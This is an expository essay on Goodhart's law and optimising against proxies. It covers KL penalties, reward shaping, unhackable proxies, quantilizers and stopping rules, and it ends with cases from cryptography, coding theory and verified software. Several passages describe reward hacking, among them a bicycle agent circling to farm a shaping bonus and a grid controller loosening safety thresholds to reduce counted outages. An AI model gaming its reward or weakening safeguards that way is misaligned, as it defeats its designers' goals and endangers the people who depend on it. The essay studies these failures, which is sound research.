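One precaution is to stay near a baseline where the proxy is known to work. Engineers who train language models on human ratings often do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's values under the baseline have a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy value with an arbitrarily small divergence from the baseline.

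The method is to produce an extremely high proxy value on rare occasions and otherwise behave exactly like the baseline. Suppose the baseline's proxy value exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The table shows two policies that make high values more common. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, another measure of distance that gives more weight to large changes in probability.

| Threshold t | Baseline chance of exceeding it | New chance | Rise in average proxy | Kullback–Leibler | Rényi |
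|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

Both policies raise the average proxy value by 15, but the more extreme one incurs a much smaller Kullback–Leibler penalty. If the baseline followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 112. The more extreme policy hardly changes the goal, because it acts like the baseline 99,999 times out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call an outcome "catastrophic" when, as here, the proxy rises sharply but the goal does no better than without optimisation.

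The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. When the goal and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the goal's expected value grow without limit. The penalty can therefore be adequate under favourable assumptions, but using it doesn't make those assumptions true.

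Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose instead penalising the Rényi divergence, which rises in the table as the policy becomes more extreme. They prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the average proxy value can rise for a family of distributions that includes some heavy tails, though not power laws like the one above. This closes the loophole, but it limits only the proxy, and a policy that stays within the budget may still do nothing for the goal.

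Changing the proxy may work better than penalising distance. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe, but it has a drawback where extremes matter. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest combining several proxies with independent errors. A plain average reduces the typical error but keeps the heaviest tail, so they suggest using robust statistics instead.

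The median is a simple example. Suppose a school sets three exams, and each paper leaks independently to one pupil in 1,000. If the school takes the median of the three scores, a pupil needs to see two papers in advance to be sure of full marks, which happens to about one pupil in 330,000. This calculation no longer holds if all the papers leak from the same office, because the leaks are then not independent.

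### What the models leave out

These results depend on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, which users rarely know. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's open problems include estimating this tail from a sample and telling whether the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Even when a sample contains extreme errors, measuring them requires knowing how well the options that produced them meet the goal. Kwa and colleagues examined two models trained to judge text and found mostly light tails in samples of 16,000 to 30,000 texts. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they considered, and they say they cannot rule out something worse among the rest.

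The noise models also leave out trade-offs, which *Constructing Goodhart* argues cause most of the harm. It uses the old story of a Soviet nail factory that has to maximise the number of nails. At first, better machines may produce more nails without making them worse. Once the factory has made all such improvements, it can raise the number further only by making the nails smaller or weaker. A comment on the essay gives a simpler example with two quantities, x and y, whose squares may add up to at most 2. The goal is x + y and the proxy is x. The best choice is 1 of each, for a total of 2, but maximising x gives 1.41 of x and no y, so the total falls even though there is no random error. The essay also describes the safe case, in which the factory's decisions affect the value of its output only through the proxy.

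A more basic problem is that "the top 1%" only makes sense for a fixed population of options. An optimiser that designs options, or changes the world they operate in, isn't drawing from that population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation algorithm for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The proxy is accurate except that it underestimates the strength of that drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest proxy value scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539.

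The researchers could compute the goal for every setting in that simulation, but a school has no data on a coaching method that nobody has invented. The school could rely on the 2ε bound for such a method only if it had some reason, other than past scores, to believe that no method could push exam scores more than ε away from reading ability.

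## Mathematical results on reward functions and limited optimisation

If a proxy is built so that its error cannot depend on what anyone does, no method can push it far from its goal. Researchers can sometimes do this exactly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the chance of taking each action. A reward function scores every step. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps ahead has a weight of γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. A policy's value is the average total it earns. Here the goal is a policy's value under the reward function the designer intends, and the proxy is its value under the one the program receives.

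### A bonus for progress that cannot mislead

Suppose a program steers a simulated bicycle and earns a reward only when it reaches a distant flag. Random steering almost never reaches the flag, so designers often add small rewards for progress, which is called shaping. In a well-known case, the program earned a bonus for riding towards its target and lost nothing for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a bonus of 1 per metre, a loop that goes 10 metres away and 10 metres back would earn 10 on each lap.

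Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of bonus without this flaw. The designer picks a function Φ of the situation, called a potential, such as minus the distance to the flag. A step from situation s to situation s′ then earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole ride the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

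The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one. After n steps only −Φ(s₀) and γⁿΦ(sₙ) remain, and the latter shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on, provided Φ is bounded. The total bonus therefore depends only on where the bicycle started, so circling forever earns the same total as riding straight to the flag. This is even easier to see without discounting, because riding 10 metres away from the flag reduces the total bonus by 10 and riding back restores it.

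This escape from Goodhart's law is exact because the discrepancy between proxy and goal is the same for every policy. Policies therefore rank in the same order under both, and a program that stops short of the best policy still benefits from every improvement it makes. When a ride can end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer shrinks towards zero, so the designer has to set the potential to zero at every ending, including a fall 50 metres from the flag.

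Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward function other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a worse policy come out best. They trace some well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that did not come from a potential. Designers who know more about a task can safely make other changes, such as cutting the reward for an action that the best policy never takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of changes that leave the best policies in a given task the same.

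Shaping preserves which policies are optimal under the original reward function, so it also preserves the function's mistakes. If the designer forgot to penalise hitting pedestrians, the shaped reward has the same omission.

### Substitutes that never reverse a preference

Designers more often have a proxy that differs from the goal in substance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value. In one example, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. The numbers below are the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen.

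| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Unhackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No: the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No: the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

Leaving out a detail is harmless here as long as everything left out matters less than any difference the proxy measures. But even the two safe proxies fail if the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, one robot could clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first robot has the higher proxy value, 0.6 against 0.5, but the lower true value, 0.6 against 1.5.

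Skalse and colleagues prove that if the program can use any policy, including random ones, and neither the proxy nor the goal treats all policies as equally good, then the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. If we plot policies by these visit counts, the value under each reward function rises fastest in one direction. When these directions differ for two reward functions, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. The program can take such a step because random policies let it shift its visit counts by arbitrarily small amounts.

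The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy value is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for small steps in every direction.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call this standard "clearly too restrictive" and prefer to define reward hacking by whether the true reward falls below some threshold. Skalse and colleagues largely concede the point. Under their standard, any reversal counts against a proxy, even if it is tiny or training would never come across it. They note that a program learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it does little harm if a dishwashing reward undervalues a policy that would. A proxy that is within ε of the true reward for every policy may contain countless reversals, but maximising it still gives a true reward within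 2ε of the best possible. The theorem therefore allows near-perfect proxies, though it rules out perfect agreement between different rankings.

When the program has only a finite list of policies, however, for instance because it cannot act at random, there are gaps between the plotted points, and we can turn the direction of a reward function slightly without reversing the ranking of any pair. If we keep turning until the first pair ties, we get a proxy that scores some policies equally where the goal ranks one higher, but never reverses the goal's ranking. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to show that every reward function has an unhackable substitute with a different ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their statement by excluding lists of policies whose visit counts all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a list of two policies, since two reward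 functions that each rank one policy above the other must either agree completely or disagree completely.

This is an existence result, so checking a particular proxy still requires knowing how the goal ranks the policies. That may be feasible if there are few enough of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, a reference policy and one optimised for the current proxy, and proves under its assumptions that the proxy does not reverse their order. This gives a modest but useful guarantee that the trained policy is no worse than the reference if it scores higher on the proxy.

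### Features that the proxy leaves out

The theorem applies to trivial and disastrous reversals alike. Skalse and colleagues describe a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) on the size of the loss. When a proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, optimising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The result assumes that each feature has decreasing marginal utility, so that a further loss matters more when little is left, and that improving one feature requires giving up more and more of the others.

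The nail factory illustrates these assumptions. Let x be the number of nails and y their strength. Both draw on the same steel and labour, so we require x² + y² ≤ 2. The proxy is x and the goal is ln x + ln y.

| Number of nails, x | Strength, y | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.27 |
| 1.41 | 0.11 | −1.87 |
| 1.4142 | 0.006 | −4.74 |

The goal improves only until the spare resources run out, which happens in the second row. The last 0.3% of output reduces the goal by more than all the earlier losses combined, and the goal falls without limit as x approaches √2.

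This outcome requires both assumptions. If the factory could make more nails without using anything that strength depends on, ignoring strength would do no harm. And if the goal were x + y, as in the simpler version of this trade-off, the loss would have a limit. A minimum standard would also greatly reduce the loss. If an inspector rejected nails with a strength below 0.8, the factory would stop at an x of 1.17 and the goal would fall only to −0.07. But the inspector would have to know that strength matters, which the proxy's designer had overlooked.

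### How much a designer would have to communicate

Designers may be unable to list everything that matters, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy derive a lower bound on how much they need to convey. They imagine an agent that knows how the world will respond to every policy and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

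Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. One is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the world or the goal. An untrained robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value that results when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the goal. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They assume that the second value is much lower, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

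To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ q)

bits of mutual information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the possible worlds, with which the agent could bring about any one particular outcome if it tried. The number q is the second reference value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q.

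The factor 1/p comes from the need for a contingency plan. Suppose you send a friend to an unfamiliar town to buy you dinner, and each dish has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on sale there. You have to write your instructions before your friend leaves, and your friend can't infer from one dish you like whether you would like another. You need to list about 1,000 dishes you like to have a reasonable chance that one is available.

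If V† is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, the designer must convey at least 4 billion bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so even if good outcomes are so rare that q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, D is only about 165 bits. The paper uses far larger numbers for a program that maintains a company's software. It supposes that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the plan would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

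The bound therefore depends heavily on assuming that no outcome is likely to be attainable and that rewards are independent across outcomes. Real preferences have patterns. Someone who wants "any vegetable curry", for example, would accept a great many dishes. The paper's second theorem covers this case by putting outcomes into known groups, with equal rewards within each group, so that p becomes the chance of attaining a group. The paper argues that p may hardly rise, but this assumes that the world is deterministic and that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The second assumption seems wrong for broad groups, since a town that doesn't sell one particular curry may well sell another. If some acceptable group is nearly always attainable, 1/p is close to 1 and the huge number disappears.

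A defender of the bound could reply that broad groups are rarely uniform. The paper gives the example of a program that runs a power grid and has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The outcomes with few outages are therefore not all equally good. The designer can add a rule against loosening thresholds, but has to think of it first. How much the bound matters in practice seems to depend on whether a manageable number of rules can separate good outcomes from bad ones, and the theorem assumes an answer instead of deriving one.

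The bound also requires the goal to be independent of what is attainable, but the two are often related, as when people like the food that their local shops sell. It also requires the designer to fix the objective before the agent learns about the world. If your friend can call from the shop and read out the menu, you only need to judge the dishes on it, and you no longer need the contingency plan. The paper suggests that agents could keep learning about preferences as they act. The theorem doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, for instance by how closely they imitate a person's.

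### Weaker optimisation

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. Limiting optimisation means deciding where to stop, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful. Several methods avoid the need to locate that point, but each requires some other knowledge.

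Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from the geometry of visit counts. They measure how far a proxy is from the goal by the angle between the two directions, which is zero when the rankings are identical. At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also improves the goal if the angle is below 90°. But visit counts have limits, since a program cannot take an action fewer than zero times. When training reaches a limit, it has to move along that limit, and the new direction may lead away from the goal.

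Suppose the goal lies at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the next step lies at an angle φ from the proxy. The goal is then at most φ + θ from the step, so the step is sure to improve the goal as long as φ + θ is below 90°. This is the same as requiring that

cos φ > sin θ.

The left side is the proxy's rate of improvement as a fraction of its maximum possible rate, which the designer can observe during training. If θ is 30°, training should stop when this fraction drops below 50%. If θ is 10°, training can continue until it drops below 17%.

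Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees, using proxies made by blending the true reward with a random one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on how the researchers built the proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often proxies fail in practice. With the rule, the drop never occurred, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule gives up this reward because it has to be safe for every goal within the angle θ, and the actual goal is usually not the worst of them.

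The designer must know an upper limit for the angle θ. Training stops too soon if the estimate is too high, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule if it is too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or by having experts evaluate the true reward of some policies, which may be expensive.

Another option is to limit how far ahead an agent plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies agents that have the right reward function but an inaccurate model of the world. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, and suppose the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability when it predicts what follows an action. The model then misjudges the value of any policy by at most

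h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

If δ is 1% and the horizon is 10 steps, the error is at most 0.83 out of a possible 10. By the 2ε argument, an agent that trusts the model loses at most 1.65. With a horizon of 100 steps, the error can reach almost 50 out of 100, and the 2ε argument gives practically no guarantee. This limit is useful only to someone who knows δ, and δ has to hold for every action in every situation, including those nobody has tried.

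*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also proves a more hopeful theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. It considers an agent that is penalised for departing from the best policies someone could choose without knowing the true reward. However few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than those starting policies. The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus unbiased random noise. When optimisation begins, the true reward rises at a rate proportional to the strength of the copy and to how much the starting policies differ in true value. The theorem doesn't apply if those policies are all equally good.

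The gain can be tiny. If the proxy contains a copy of the true goal at a tenth of full strength, and the true values of the starting policies have a variance of 0.01, the gain starts at 0.001 per unit of optimisation pressure. A designer also can't use the theorem to work out the right amount of pressure. To apply it, the designer needs a harmless starting point, a proxy whose errors are unrelated to the goal, and some way to notice when more pressure stops helping.

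Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, require no assumption about the proxy at all to limit harm. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of plans, such as the plans a careful person might make. Instead of choosing the plan with the highest proxy value, it picks one at random from the top fraction q of them. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so for any harm that cannot be negative,

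expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source.

If one in a million of the original plans would cause a disaster, picking at random from the top 1% by proxy value raises the chance to at most one in 10,000. Picking from the top millionth gives no protection, because the disastrous plans might be exactly the ones with the highest proxy values. Similarly, best-of-n sampling multiplies the chance of disaster by at most n. Limiting this factor also prevents rare events from becoming vastly more likely, which a Kullback–Leibler penalty can allow.

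The bound applies only to harm, and the benefit still depends on the proxy. A quantilizer's user mainly has to know how dangerous the trusted source is, and confirming a disaster rate of one in a million takes millions of sample plans.

The user also has to apply the method to whole plans. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular choices in a row, and the trusted source makes each of them one time in ten, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in 10 billion. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of complete plans raises this to at most one in a billion, but one that picks from the top tenth at every step could make the disaster certain.

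## Engineering cases with a proved specification

The theorems about reward functions apply only as far as their assumptions match the world, and few people have been able to test such a match for long. Cryptographers, communication engineers and programmers are exceptions. Each group wrote down a formal target, proved that a design met it, and then used the design for years against spies, noise or millions of test programs.

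### A cipher with a proof

A one-time pad is a list of random digits that a sender and a receiver share in advance and use only once. Suppose their codebook gives the word "agreed" the number 2839, and the next four digits on the pad are 5174. The sender adds the two numbers digit by digit without carrying, so that 3 + 7 gives 0, and transmits 7903. The receiver subtracts the pad digits in the same way and gets 2839 back.

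An eavesdropper who intercepts 7903 can try all 10,000 possible pads, but this gets her nowhere. Pad 5174 gives 2839, pad 3593 gives 4410, which might mean "refused", and every other four-digit message also fits exactly one pad. All pads are equally likely, so each message had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of producing 7903. By Bayes' rule,

P(message | 7903) = P(message) × (1/10,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = P(message).

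With a one-time pad, an eavesdropper's beliefs about the message are the same after she intercepts the transmission as before. Claude Shannon called this perfect secrecy, meaning zero mutual information between the message and the transmission, which is the condition in Wentworth's argument. People had believed for decades that the pad was unbreakable before Shannon proved it. The textbook *Cryptography* gives his theorem for ciphers with equal numbers of messages, keys and possible transmissions. Such a cipher has perfect secrecy if and only if the sender uses every key with equal probability and, for any given message and transmission, exactly one key turns the first into the second.

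The theorem holds even if the eavesdropper has unlimited time and computing power, so this is an exact escape from Goodhart's law under any amount of optimisation pressure. But the theorem covers only what she can learn from the transmitted digits. She still knows that somebody sent a message, and roughly how long it was. The pad doesn't prevent tampering either. If an enemy changes the first transmitted digit from 7 to 8, the receiver reads 3839 instead of 2839, and the enemy can do this without knowing the message or the pad.

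### The pads that Soviet agencies used twice

The theorem also requires a fresh pad for every message. The table shows what happens if the sender uses 5174 again.

| | First message | Second message | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 2839 | 4410 | 8429 |
| Pad | 5174 | 5174 | 0000 |
| Transmission | 7903 | 9584 | 8429 |

Subtracting one transmission from the other cancels the pad and leaves the difference between the two messages. An eavesdropper who guesses either message correctly can then work out the other.

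During the Second World War, Soviet diplomats, trade officials and spies encoded their telegrams with a codebook and then added digits from one-time pads. American cable companies had been collecting these telegrams for the US Army since 1939. According to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, an overview from the US National Security Agency (NSA), nobody made a serious attempt to read them until February 1943, because the system was supposed to be unbreakable. But under pressure from the German advance on Moscow, the company that made pads for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key and sent the duplicates to users far apart. Hatch (2022) points out in *Venona* that none of those users could tell that anyone else had the same page.

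The Americans first had to find pairs of messages that shared a pad page. In October 1943 Richard Hallock's team found signs of repeated key in the trade telegrams. A year later Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the Soviets were transmitting some groups of pad digits openly in their messages. If the same group appeared in the same position in two messages, both had used the same page. Analysts had believed that two messages on one page were too few to work with, and they had to invent new techniques. After removing the pad digits, they still had to reconstruct the underlying codebook.

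The work, later named Venona, continued until 1980 and yielded at least partial readings of about 3,000 messages out of many thousands. According to Robert L. Benson's history of the project for the NSA, analysts could read 1.8% of the KGB's New York telegrams to Moscow from 1942, 15% from 1943 and 49% from 1944, and 1.5% of its Washington telegrams from 1945. These differences reflect changes in the codes and the number of available telegrams as well as the effect of duplicate pages.

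The gaps in the translations are more informative. Analysts marked a passage "unrecovered" if they could in principle have solved it but had too little material, and "unrecoverable" if the Soviet mistake had not affected it and no analyst could ever solve it. The second label partly reflects trust in Shannon's theorem, since analysts who accepted the theorem had no reason to keep trying. Still, the same people attacked both kinds of passage with the same tools for up to 37 years, and their success depended on the repeated key.

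### What the machine gave off

A pad can also fail when everyone uses it correctly. The US Army and Navy protected their wartime teleprinter traffic with one-time pads on tape, and a Bell Telephone machine combined the tape with the message. *TEMPEST*, a declassified NSA history, describes how a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike whenever the machine advanced a step. When he examined the spikes closely, he could read the original message.

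The Army's Signal Corps doubted that an enemy could do this outside a laboratory. Bell engineers therefore set up in a building about 80 feet from one of its cipher centres, across a street in New York, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

Bell then built a shielded version of the machine, which the Signal Corps rejected because it overheated and was hard to operate and repair. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communication centres. The edge of such a zone is only about 50 feet from its middle, closer than the Bell engineers had been. A later rule required 200 feet in every direction. The NSA admits that this figure was arbitrary and was simply the largest zone most stations could reasonably maintain.

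In the 1950s American analysts tested every other cipher machine they had, and all of them radiated. They also found information in power supply fluctuations and in the sounds the machines made. Some remedies failed. For example, engineers modified teleprinters so that each character produced one spike instead of five, but the height of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could still read it quickly.

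Shannon's theorem still held. The transmitted digits carried no information about the message, but the eavesdropper also received a second signal that his model did not include. This is a historical instance of the kind of leak Wentworth describes in his thought experiment about a radio.

### Codes close to the limit of a channel

The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie (2015) writes that Shannon's classified 1945 report on cryptography was the root of both his paper on communication (1948) and his paper on secrecy (1949). A cipher should leave no mutual information between the message and what an outsider receives, whereas a communication channel should carry as much mutual information as possible between its input and its output. The channel's capacity is the most it can carry per transmitted symbol.

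Suppose a channel loses half of all bits at random, and the receiver can see which ones are missing. Its capacity, the upper limit on the rate of reliable communication, is half a bit per transmitted bit. Even a sender who knew in advance which bits would arrive, and used only those, could not exceed this rate. Shannon showed that a sender without this knowledge can get as close to that rate as desired, with as few errors as desired.

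Shannon's proof showed that good codes exist but did not provide a practical one. Designers want the receiver to recover the message, but they cannot test a code with millions of bits against every pattern of noise. They instead search for codes with a high threshold, which is the calculated amount of noise a code can withstand if its blocks are very long.

In a low-density parity-check code, the sender adds bits so that many small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. If one bit in a group is missing, the others determine it. For example, let every bit belong to three groups and every group contain six bits, which leaves room for one message bit in every two. Suppose the channel loses a share ε of the bits, and let x be the chance that a bit is still unknown after some rounds of filling in. A group can supply a missing bit only if its other five bits are known, which has a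 probability of (1 − x)⁵. When a bit is about to help one of its groups, only its other two groups count as sources, since otherwise the bit would serve as evidence for itself. It is then still unknown if the channel lost it and both of those groups fail:

new x = ε × [1 − (1 − x)⁵]².

If ε is below about 0.429, repeating this calculation brings x down to zero. The receiver therefore recovers everything at a loss of 42%, but at 44% it gets stuck with about 28% of all bits unknown. This code falls well short of the theoretical limit, which is a loss of 50% for codes that send one message bit for every two bits sent.

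Designers come closer to the limit by varying how many groups each bit belongs to, as Richardson, Shokrollahi and Urbanke did in *Design of Capacity-Approaching Irregular Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2001). Chung, Forney and colleagues took the search further in *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (2001), for a channel that adds bell-curve noise to every bit. Their best code had a threshold within 0.0045 decibels of the limit, so it needs only about 0.1% more signal power than the theoretical minimum.

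*The Capacity of Low-Density Parity-Check Codes Under Message-Passing Decoding* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2001) proves a connection between this proxy and the goal. Below the threshold, a code picked at random from the family almost certainly achieves any error rate the designer chooses, provided it is long enough. Chung and colleagues also simulated a somewhat simpler code with blocks of ten million bits. It came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, or about 0.9% of extra power, with one wrong bit in a million. This is an impressive bounded escape, but the simulated noise came from the same model as the theory, so the test checked the effect of finite blocks and did not measure performance on real channels.

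Capacity also does not account for delay. At a million bits per second, a block of ten million bits takes ten seconds to arrive, which would ruin a telephone call. Satellite television, Wi-Fi and 5G mobile networks use codes from this family with much shorter blocks, which makes them somewhat less efficient.

The proof assumes a memoryless channel, in which the noise affects each bit independently. Real interference often comes in bursts. Suppose a channel loses 42% of bits on average, as in the case where the receiver recovered everything, but loses 20% in half of the blocks and 64% in the other half. The code in the example recovers every block that loses 20%. No code that carries one message bit for every two bits sent can recover the blocks that lose 64%, because only 36% of their bits arrive.

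Engineers deal with this by spreading each block over a longer stretch of time, sending at a lower rate than the model permits, or asking for a repeat when decoding fails. Asking for a repeat works only if the failure is noticed. A receiver can usually detect that its groups of bits don't add up, but the sender of a Soviet telegram could not tell from the message that someone else had already used the page.

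### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates software written in a language such as C into instructions for a processor. The goal is for the translated program to do what the original code specifies. Compiler developers mostly check this with fixed collections of test programs, so passing those tests is their proxy.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested how well the proxy worked by building Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number that summarises its results. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If they differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This method works only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of behaviour that leave a program without a defined meaning and 52 more where the compiler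 may choose, and much of Csmith's complexity goes into avoiding them.

Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. One version of GCC mistranslated a comparison so that the compiled program treated 1 as greater than 255.

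Test coverage, the share of a compiler's own code that the tests exercise, is another popular measure, and it did no better than the fixed tests. When Yang and colleagues added their random programs to the existing collections, coverage barely improved, although those programs exposed bugs that the collections had missed. They were also wary of their own statistics, noting that a compiler's developers could reduce its crash rate to zero by deleting the error messages and always reporting success.

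Unlike the other compilers, CompCert had machine-checked proofs that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. The researchers still found six bugs that made it produce wrong results, all in the front end, which first reads the C code and was not yet covered by the proofs. In one, CompCert treated −1 as greater than 1. Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold anything below −32,768. The description left out this limit because CompCert's developers assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers, which it did.

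Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimising steps, where the other compilers had many. By early 2011 the researchers had spent about six CPU-years (six years of work for one processor) testing CompCert, and the version then under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

A long run of passed tests can also mean that developers have fixed whatever a particular test finds. A comment on the blog of John Regehr, who co-wrote the study, makes this point about a later comparison between testing tools, in which the compilers had had several years to develop "an immunity to Csmith". This could explain some of CompCert's clean record in the front end, where the developers fixed the reported bugs and extended the proofs, but not its record in the optimising steps, where there had been nothing to fix. Csmith's programs at the time also left some language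 features untested, including floating-point numbers, text strings and recursion.

A correct compiler also preserves the mistakes in the program it translates. If a programmer forgets to check a password, CompCert's proof guarantees that the translated program will not check it either.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

An operating-system kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another, so a single bug in it can expose everything that runs on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, originally about 8,700 lines of C. Heiser (2026) describes it in *seL4* as the first kernel with a mathematical proof that its implementation follows a specification of what it should do. Small size alone doesn't make a kernel secure, and Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built on small kernels.

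*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* lists the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code as assumed correct in the first proof. The developers no longer ask users to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool now verifies its output, at least at moderate levels of optimisation.

According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs also depend on the correctness of about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel into its starting state, on the correct handling of caches, the small fast memories that hold copies of recent data, and on the hardware working as advertised. Users also have to check that the proofs apply to their own version. In the forum discussion *Which code is verified?*, a developer explains that all C code in a verified configuration has a proof, has an explicit assumption attached, or never runs as part of the kernel. A kernel built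 for a different type of processor may contain code that fits none of these categories.

A separate proof covers the flow of information between programs. The research group Trustworthy Systems says that this proof includes all the storage inside the kernel through which one program might pass data to another, but not timing channels. Through a timing channel, a program can sometimes infer what another is doing from how long its own operations take, for instance when they slow down because the other program has pushed the first program's data out of a shared cache. As with the spikes from the Bell machine, the signal comes from a physical side effect that the model omits.

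Recent flaws are consistent with these limits. In *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the seL4 developers recommend upgrading to version 17.0.0 for its security fixes, and thank the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. They say the audit strengthened the parts of the kernel "that the formal proofs do not make guarantees about". This is the developers' own account, but the proofs are public and anyone can rerun them.

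Two other flaws show how such gaps arise. In one, a program could request a kernel cache operation on memory it had permission only to read. The kernel permitted this but the hardware did not, and the whole system halted. The other flaw affected only certain multicore ARM systems, a configuration the verification did not cover.

### How far the pattern goes

The failures in these cases came from assumptions, omissions and misuse, and almost never from the proved relation. This is only weak evidence that the proofs helped, because a machine-checked proof can hardly fail in the part it covers. The comparisons within the cases are better evidence. Venona's analysts read messages that shared a one-time-pad page but could not read the passages whose pages were used only once. Csmith found bugs in optimisers that had no proofs but found none in the proved steps. The proofs therefore seem to have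 prevented failures.

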